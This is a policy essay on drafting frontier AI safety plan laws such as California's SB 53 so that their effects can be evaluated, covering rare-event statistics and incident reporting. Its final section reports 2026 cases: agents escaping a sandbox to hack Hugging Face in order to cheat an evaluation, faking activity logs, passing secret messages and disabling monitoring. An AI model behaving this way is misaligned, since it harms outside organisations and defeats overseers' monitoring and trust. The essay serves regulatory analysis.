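# Writing frontier AI safety plan laws so that their effects can be evaluated

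## What safety plan laws require, and what it means to evaluate one

A safety plan law requires AI developers to write, publish and follow their own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The first in the United States is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. All three laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and leave the choice of precautions largely to the companies. State officials do not prescribe how to test a model or when to hold one back, but they can seek a fine from a large company that breaks its own published rules.

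It is hard to find out whether such a law works, because catastrophes are so rare that a typical year would look much the same with or without it. A legislature that wants the law to be evaluated has to plan for that when drafting it, by deciding what the law is for, what records it will generate and what evaluators could compare those records with.

### SB 53's coverage and duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes the original training run and later training that adjusts the model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if its corporate group had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the law's fuller duties.

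The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
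- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition considerably. Ten thousand separate small frauds by autonomous AI agents could cost more than $1 billion in total and still fall outside it. The definition also excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

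A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework (the statute's name for the safety plan), publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk from models it uses in-house. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

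Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, covering basics such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of third parties and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and three of them require actual harm. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate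 against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, even if it published everything on time.

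### The laws that resemble it

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closer to California's SB 53 than earlier versions were. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework topics almost word for word. Compared with SB 53, it shortens the deadline for incident reports, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and omits whistleblower protection. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

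The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. The law takes effect a year before the framework and audit duties begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

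The European Union has similar rules. Its AI Act places four broad obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. A voluntary Code of Practice turns these into detailed commitments, including a written safety framework. The EU rules cover more models than the American laws do, and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

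| Law | Models and developers | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower protection | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statement | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
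| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, plus disclosure statement and yearly independent audit | 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 operations, or by designation | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the Code | 2 August 2025 |

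All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal government could also challenge or override the state laws. CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to litigate against state AI laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What evaluability means

In February 2026 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness after a month in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). That was fair, but waiting only helps if it gives evaluators evidence they can use.

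A law's evaluability is how reliably someone can assess its effects, given its stated aims, the data it produces and the comparisons it allows. The idea comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether public programmes achieve what they are meant to. In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, saw that many evaluations of federal programmes ended without a usable answer, often because nobody had settled what the programme was supposed to achieve. They proposed doing a cheap "evaluability assessment" before paying for a full evaluation. The assessor checks whether the programme has clear goals, whether its activities could plausibly lead to them, whether the necessary data exist and whether the people in charge would act on a result. Legislators do best to ask these questions about a bill before they pass it, because afterwards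 it is too late to record a baseline.

Evaluability is easy to confuse with transparency, which means that outsiders can see what developers do, and with accountability, which means that somebody can make a developer answer for a breach. It also differs from effectiveness, because an effective safety law lowers the risk whether or not anyone can tell. SB 53 might already have halved the chance of an AI-assisted attack, but if every available measurement would look the same had the law achieved nothing, nobody could know. A law that is easy to evaluate may also turn out to be useless, and legislators would then have good grounds to repeal it.

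SB 53's clause on capability thresholds provides transparency but not evaluability, because each large developer defines its own thresholds. Suppose one company sets its threshold for biological risk at a model that gives a novice real help in reproducing a known pathogen, while another sets it at a model that helps experts design a new one. Both publish their thresholds, test honestly and report that no model has crossed them. They have met the clause's requirements, but a reader still cannot tell whose models are more dangerous or add up the results across the industry. If the companies change their thresholds at the yearly review, this year's results can't be compared with last year's either. Common tests would help, but Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly mandates specific ones. The California Legislature called for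 "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law's operative sections standardise the topics and leave the choice of measures to the companies. Illinois requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, which will help researchers collect the figures but won't make them comparable.

There is a decent argument for letting companies keep their own yardsticks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. If legislators had written a test into the statute in 2025, it might well be obsolete by now. But this is a stronger argument against fixed rules of conduct than against common reporting. A company could keep its own thresholds for deciding what to do and also report one or two shared measurements. An agency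 would choose and update these measurements, and at each change companies would run the old test alongside the new one for a year.

### From legal duty to harm

A safety plan law can reduce harm only through a chain of five links: legal duty, written plan, actual practice, level of risk, and harm. For example, the law requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights (legal duty). The developer might promise in its framework that no single employee can copy the weights off its servers (written plan). Engineers then follow that control, or they bypass it when a deadline is close (actual practice). If they follow it, the chance that a thief obtains the model falls (level of risk). If a thief would otherwise have used the model in a mass-casualty attack, fewer people die (harm).

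At the level of legal duty, an evaluator needs to know which companies the law binds, for which models and from what date. This can be hard to establish, because developers seldom publish their training totals and SB 53 creates no public register of covered companies. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from two developers, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, though such a count may miss some. New York's list of filers will give researchers a known population to start from.

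Written plans are the easiest link to study. A researcher can score whether each plan covers the ten topics and whether its promises are specific enough for someone to recognise a breach, then track how the wording changes. SB 53 suits this kind of study because it requires companies to publish the plan, each material revision and the reason for it, subject to redactions.

Evidence of actual practice would include whether the promised tests ran before a release, whether the safeguards were switched on and how many exceptions executives granted. For this evidence, SB 53 depends mostly on the companies' own summaries, on whistleblowers and on the ban on misleading statements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and the statute's text supports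 the objection. According to CSIS, California legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. In September 2026 the state adopted two further laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These laws may supply the auditors, but Illinois has gone further by requiring a yearly audit in its safety plan law itself.

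Risk cannot be measured directly, so an evaluator has to use proxies, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, the share of attempts in which hired attackers get past a model's safeguards, or the number of near misses per million agent runs. The evaluator also has to argue separately that each proxy changes with the risk. Harms such as deaths and property losses are comparatively easy to count, but events above SB 53's thresholds are too rare for an evaluator to learn much from the count.

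So the links that are easy to measure are the furthest from what people care about, and a good result at one link doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A fine for breaking the plan gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. Compliance could then look perfect because the plans had become empty, so a compliance rate means little unless someone also scores the plans. Causes other than the law can also produce good results. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily, so the mere existence of a framework in 2026 is no evidence that the law had an effect.

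### The dispute over SB 53's aim

An evaluator also has to know which link the law is supposed to change. SB 53 has no purpose clause, only sixteen legislative findings, which suggest two different aims, creating transparency and addressing catastrophic risk. Roughly half the findings concern transparency, reporting or evidence. The last one opens with "It is the intent of the Legislature to create more transparency", then adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", without specifying what else it depends on. But the finding just before it refers to potential catastrophic risk, "which this act aims to address".

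The case for judging SB 53 as a disclosure law starts with its official name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, his office described it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a "transparency requirement for the largest AI companies". The law sets no maximum level of risk and gives no official the power to stop a release. On this view, the words "in part" put responsibility for safety with the companies, and it would be unfair to fault a disclosure law for failing to do something it was never meant to do.

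Those who judge SB 53 as a safety law can point to the duty to comply. The law punishes a company that publishes an accurate plan and then doesn't follow it, while a pure disclosure law would punish only hiding the plan or lying about it. The added penalty makes sense only if legislators cared about the conduct itself. Incident reports also go to an emergency services office. In the press, Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise judged SB 53 as a law to prevent accidents, cybercrimes and other catastrophic outcomes, and one that industry lobbying had weakened. "In part" can then be read as acknowledging that any statute can do only so much, since the law compels some of the care that the finding mentions.

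The view that these laws are meant to help shape later policy has gained ground in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policies. It traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A participant in the online discussion *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* made the related argument that the laws establish frontier AI and catastrophic risk as things for government to regulate, and that the benefit comes later, if good third-party auditing makes stronger rules possible.

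An evaluator could judge SB 53 a success under one of these readings and a failure under another. Suppose that by 2029 every large developer publishes a full framework, keeps to it and reports incidents on time, but the models have become far more useful to attackers. SB 53 would have succeeded as a disclosure law. Its success as a safety law would be unclear, because the risk might have risen further without it, and only a comparison could show whether it would have. It would have succeeded as a source of evidence if legislators learned enough from the reports to write a better law, even one that replaced it. If instead lawyers reduced the frameworks to generalities while engineers tightened security to avoid a reportable incident, SB 53 would have failed as a disclosure law but might have worked as a safety law.

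SB 53 is best read as using disclosure to reduce catastrophic risk. Its finding on catastrophic risk is the only one that states what the act "aims" to do, and the duty to comply would be odd if disclosure were the goal in itself. This reading is a judgment about ambiguous wording, though, and New York's version gives some support to the other one. The New York State Senate kept the finding about transparency and collective safety but left out the one that names catastrophic risk as the act's target.

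A drafter could state the law's aims in two sentences, one saying that the law is meant to reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident and the other that it is meant to give the legislature the information to judge whether it does. The political objection is that vague bills pass more easily, because a member who will vote for disclosure may oppose anything called safety regulation. Stating the aims separately partly answers this objection, because members can support the second while doubting the first. It also lets an evaluator report on each. If separate aims would still lose too many votes, the legislature can name the links in the chain that it wants measured, without committing anyone to a view about how much the law will affect them.

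## What years without a catastrophe can show

Counting catastrophes is a weak test of whether California's SB 53 makes them less likely. If ten years pass without one, supporters will credit the law and opponents will say that the danger was never real, but the count will be little evidence for either claim.

### The rule of three

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial ends with no cases of a feared side effect. The drug may still cause it, because the trial may have been too small to detect a rare harm. But the result does limit how common the harm can be. Statisticians estimate that limit with the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after zero events in n units of observation.

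The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events. If events occur independently at a constant rate r, that chance over n units is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. At any higher rate, researchers would see at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time, so if they see none, they can rule out those rates with 95 per cent confidence. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used this calculation in its planning. If none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000.

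For a safety plan law, the unit can be a developer-year, meaning one developer watched for one year. If seven large developers go a year without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3/7, or about 0.43 catastrophes per developer-year. At that rate, the seven companies would cause three catastrophes a year between them. A first year without a catastrophe therefore rules out only rates that hardly anyone believed. Ten years without one would still be compatible with a catastrophe somewhere in the industry about every three years. Bringing the limit for the whole industry down to 1 per cent a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

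### Comparing a 1 per cent risk with half of it

An evaluator mainly wants to know whether the law lowered the risk. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe across the industry is 1 per cent if the law achieves nothing and 0.5 per cent if it works. (Both figures are only for illustration, since nobody knows the true rate.)

| Outcome over ten years | Chance at 1% a year | Chance at 0.5% a year | Ratio of the two chances |
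|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 90.5% | 95.1% | 1.05 in favour of the lower rate |
| At least one catastrophe | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.95 in favour of the higher rate |

Statisticians call the ratio in the last column a Bayes factor. Multiplying someone's earlier odds on one hypothesis against the other by this factor gives the odds they should hold after seeing the outcome. For ten quiet years the factor is e^(−0.05) divided by e^(−0.1), or about 1.05, so a person who started at 50–50 on whether the law had halved the risk would end at about 51–49. Reaching a factor of 20 would take roughly 600 quiet years.

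A catastrophe would shift the odds further, but only by a factor of about 2. The same person would still give the law about a one in three chance of having halved the risk, because even a law that halved it would leave a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in any decade. Investigators could learn far more from how the catastrophe happened, for instance whether the company had followed its own framework, than from the fact that it happened.

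Years without a catastrophe count against the most pessimistic forecasts. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 26 per cent, a decade without one would have only about a 5 per cent chance. Even after such a decade, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the forecast had been wrong all along or the law had reduced the risk.

### How long it would take to detect a halving

Evaluators usually test for a change by comparing the number of events before and after a law takes effect. They conventionally accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a change when there was none (the 5 per cent significance level) and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power).

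Let a be the expected number of catastrophes before the law. If the law halves the rate, the expected number in an equal period afterwards is a/2. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a variance of roughly 1/a + 2/a, or 3/a. To meet both conventions, the logarithm of the true ratio, ln 2 or about 0.69, must be about 2.8 times the square root of that variance. Solving for a gives 3 × (2.8/0.69)², or about 49. The evaluator therefore needs roughly 49 expected catastrophes before the law and 25 after it. At a baseline rate of 1 per cent a year, that would take about 4,900 years before the law and another 4,900 after it.

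A long record after the law can't make up for a short one before it, either. By the same formula, even with unlimited observation after the law, an evaluation would need about 1,600 years of observation before it. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about three years before SB 53 took effect.

Historians of war have argued over a similar halving. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, broke out every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years from then on. Many scholars see a lasting change after the Second World War. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying process never changed and estimated a 62 per cent chance that such a history would contain a stretch at least as peaceful as the recent one. He calculated that the calmer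 pattern would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

The figure of 4,900 years assumes that catastrophes are independent, that their rate is constant within each period and that the two periods are equally long. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that assuming constancy is normally wrong, but defends such calculations as a check under the best possible conditions. Evidence that falls short even under those conditions can't support a confident claim.

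Conditions in AI are far from ideal. Several developers' models could share a flaw and fail together, and one catastrophe would probably make every company more careful. The rate of catastrophes is also unlikely to stay constant. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that within a year AI agents had gone from reliably completing some coding tasks that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to some that take about half an hour. If more capable models doubled the risk while the law halved it, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would stay at 1 per cent, and an evaluator with 4,900 years of records on each side would conclude that the law had done nothing. If the companies' own safety research halved the risk instead, the evaluator would wrongly credit the law. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the early records would describe models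 that nobody uses any more.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power has a much longer record than frontier AI and a clearer definition of disaster. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents at commercial power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, compared with the one per 20,000 predicted in a 1975 study for the American regulator. But with only four events, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

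Rose and Sweeting also asked whether operators had learned from experience, which is close to asking whether a safety regime works. Four accidents were too few to tell, so they added less serious events from two lists. The 16 events on a list from *The Guardian* gave no evidence of learning. On energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99, the yearly rate of events per reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

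Poor records make it hard to compare nuclear accident rates. Sovacool's list includes 54 accidents at American reactors, which would have had about 15 at the rate in other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not determine whether American reactors had more accidents or whether Americans recorded them more fully. Member states report such events to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the public can see the reports for only 12 months.

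Estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about how risk changes over time. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, ran the same accident record through several models. Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt by about 8 per cent in a model with a constant accident rate, but tenfold in one that gives recent years more weight. AI evaluators would have to make the same choice with less data and a faster-changing technology.

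A fall in the number of accidents may not mean a fall in the risk of disaster, because an industry can get better at preventing ordinary accidents while its worst case stays as bad or gets worse. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compares 174 nuclear accidents by cost. Among the larger ones, the rate per reactor has fallen since the 1970s, and the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after 1980. But extreme losses became more prominent, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the damage in the whole dataset.

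### Two arguments from a quiet record

The supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. No AI catastrophe has happened since the law took effect.
2. Without the law, one probably would have.
3. Nothing else explains why none did.
4. So the law works.

Even the claim that no catastrophe has happened could be wrong. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Fifty deaths would be hard to miss, but investigators could miss an AI model's part in them, for example if they never recovered the chatbot conversations an attacker used to plan the crime.

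The argument fails because it assumes that a catastrophe would have happened without the law. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, about nine decades in ten would pass without one even if there were no law. Other factors could also help explain the absence of a catastrophe, since the major developers had published frameworks before SB 53 required them to, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies.

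The opponents' argument starts from the same fact:

1. No AI catastrophe has happened.
2. If the danger had been serious enough to justify a law, one would have.
3. So the danger was not serious.
4. So the law was needless.

This argument assumes that a serious danger is likely to cause a catastrophe within the period. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack could well justify a law, yet most decades would still pass without an attack. The argument also leaves out the law's own effect. If SB 53 lowered the risk, the industry was safer in those years than it would be if the law were repealed, as opponents want.

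*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that policymakers can rely on more than observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. The comparison makes the case for AI laws look slightly stronger than it is, because the physics of nuclear weapons is settled, while the report notes that experts disagree about the probability of severe AI harms. Opponents may therefore be right that the risk is too small to justify the law, but to show this they would need something other than the absence of a catastrophe, such as evidence that the models give attackers little help.

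### Whether anyone can assess such a law

Legislators want safety plan laws to reduce catastrophes, but counting catastrophes will not show within any useful time whether they do. Evaluators can still assess these laws because they can observe links in the causal chain other than harm. They can look at what companies promise, whether companies keep those promises and, less directly, how risky the companies' models are.

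Researchers on driverless cars have already had this dispute. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This figure follows from the rule of three. Showing that their fatality rate was 20 per cent lower, at the same 80 per cent power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock. Showing the same improvement in the crash rate would take 65 million miles, because crashes are far more common than deaths.

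*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the American insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, over about 50 million driverless miles. By March 2026 the fleet had passed 220 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That distance is still short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's easiest test.

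The comparison is imperfect because decades of research have shown that crashes are a good guide to road deaths, but nobody yet knows how well near misses or test scores track the risk of an AI catastrophe. The sceptic is also right that no evaluator will ever be able to report how many catastrophes SB 53 prevented. But evidence that a law is failing can be much firmer than evidence that it is working. If developers skip the safety tests they promised to run, the law can't be reducing risk through those tests, and an evaluator with access to the companies' records could confirm within a year that the tests were skipped.

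## Incident and near-miss reports as evidence

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a later safeguard worked. Near misses happen far more often than catastrophes, so a law that requires companies to report them could give evaluators enough events to study. California's SB 53 requires incident reports but defines a reportable incident narrowly. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, and no report to the state about any of these cases has become public.

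### What SB 53 requires companies to report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
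- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause, the last on the list, covers events that hurt nobody. Theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it injures at least one person. The clause on catastrophic risk apparently requires an actual catastrophe, as the law defines it.

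SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more widely. The definition includes unauthorised access to weights that causes only damage to property or loss of it, and the chapter covers all foundation models (general-purpose models of any size), not just frontier ones. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, because the law protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't widen the duty to report. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and cost the company millions in sales, the security staff would be dealing with a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter, but the company wouldn't have to tell the state.

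Developers send the ordinary 15-day report to California's Office of Emergency Services. But when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they make the 24-hour disclosure to an appropriate authority, which can be the police. A drafter who wants a complete count of incidents should explicitly require that the Office also receive a report of these urgent cases.

The Office accepts reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page opens to developers and the public alike. The statute requires four items in a report:

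- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The company may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The victim of an attack can also file a report as a member of the public. However, the Office is required to review only the developers' reports, and its yearly summaries will cover only the incidents it has reviewed.

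### The definition applied to the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. No injuries are known, and the known financial harm is limited. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53's loss-of-control clause requires an injury, so only the deception clause might still apply.

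*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined that clause shortly after the attack and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The paper found it unclear whether the agents had deceived the company, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A faked log deceives whoever relies on it, so the deception condition now looks fairly easy to meet.

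The exemption for evaluations is also open to dispute. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the law exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. An experiment that KQED describes with Anthropic's Mythos model comes closer to the exemption, because a researcher had challenged the model to break out of an isolated system.

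Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They argue that an attack with no injuries and little financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does name unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the statute sets no baseline for "increased", so a company can argue that the incident only revealed an existing risk.

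The state sided with the narrow reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had talked to law enforcement and other government authorities, but nothing public suggests that the company filed a report under SB 53.

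Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Without a known injury or a billion-dollar loss, these cases too would have to meet the deception clause. That could be harder than in OpenAI's case, because if a configuration error put real systems within a model's reach, the model could have attacked them without deceiving Anthropic. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 covered neither these breaches nor similar ones at Meta.

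The access to an Australian Medicare portal raises the same difficulty. Exposing health records can do people lasting harm, but exposure alone is not a bodily injury, and it would count as a catastrophe only if it caused more than $1 billion in property losses. The deception clause would apply only if a frontier model had also deceived its developer and the case demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

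A later disclosure may fit the deception clause better than any of these break-ins. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The monitoring was OpenAI's own, and the agents were in use, not being tested. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the agents malfunctioned rather than deceived anyone, or that the episode did not raise catastrophic risk.

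The state may hold reports on some of these cases that outsiders don't know about, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that apparently came from an investigation rather than from incident reports. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the allegation is right, the reporting duty missed almost all the incidents an evaluator would have wanted to count.

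### Telling near misses from other events

A legislature that wants companies to report near misses has to separate them from other things that go wrong. Suppose a company tests an agent in a closed environment that should have no internet access:

| What happens | Type of event |
|---|---|
| An engineer leaves a route to the internet open, but no agent uses it | Hazard: a condition that could lead to harm |
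| In a simulated network, the agent attacks a mock hospital against instructions | Failed test: bad behaviour with no real target in reach |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop and deletes its own notes | Harmless malfunction: a fault that could not have caused serious harm |
| The agent gets out and tries to enter a real hospital's systems, but the hospital's security stops it | Near miss |

If a law counted these together, the total would mostly depend on how much testing the companies did. A company that doubled its simulated attacks would record more failed tests, even if its agents were no more dangerous. Failed tests are still useful evidence, but evaluators should analyse them separately, as results from controlled conditions.

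An event can be a near miss for one harm and an incident for another. The attack on Hugging Face harmed the company but was at most a near miss for a catastrophe, so a report should record actual and potential harm separately.

Almost any fault "could have" led to disaster if enough other things had gone wrong. A drafter can limit this by counting an event as a near miss only if serious harm would probably have followed had one safeguard failed or one circumstance been different. The hospital example qualifies because one weak password would have been enough to cause the harm. Companies needn't report a model that gives a user a wrong date, because many other things would have to go wrong before serious harm occurred. Reviewers will still disagree about some cases, so the agency could have two of them independently classify the same sample of reports and publish how often they agree.

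### What a useful report contains

Under SB 53's deception clause, a company has to settle several hard questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to supply the facts needed to answer those questions. They would require companies to report loss of control and theft of a model even if no harm results. They would also require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

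OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This trigger depends on what could have happened, and it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It wouldn't cover agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, or a model that gave a user serious help with a pathogen. The one-safeguard test would cover more of these cases. An agency with rulemaking power could add examples as new kinds of incident appear.

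Reports also need a severity scale, or evaluators will count trivial and grave events alike. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7 and can rate an event that harmed nobody by how far it weakened a plant's layers of safeguards. A scale for AI could give each incident one score for the harm it did and another for how close it came to something worse. The Hugging Face incident would score low for actual harm and considerably higher for potential harm, partly because OpenAI's safeguards weren't the ones that stopped it. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Companies would have a reason to underrate their incidents, so the agency should re-rate a sample itself.

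Evaluators can compare reports that use the same fields. SB 53's only structured items are the date and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A more useful form would also record the model involved, whether it was in training, testing or use, which safeguards the company had switched off, and how many outside organisations the incident affected. It should also record who detected the incident, how they detected it and how long that took. If outsiders keep discovering a company's incidents before the company does, its monitoring is poor regardless of how many incidents it reports.

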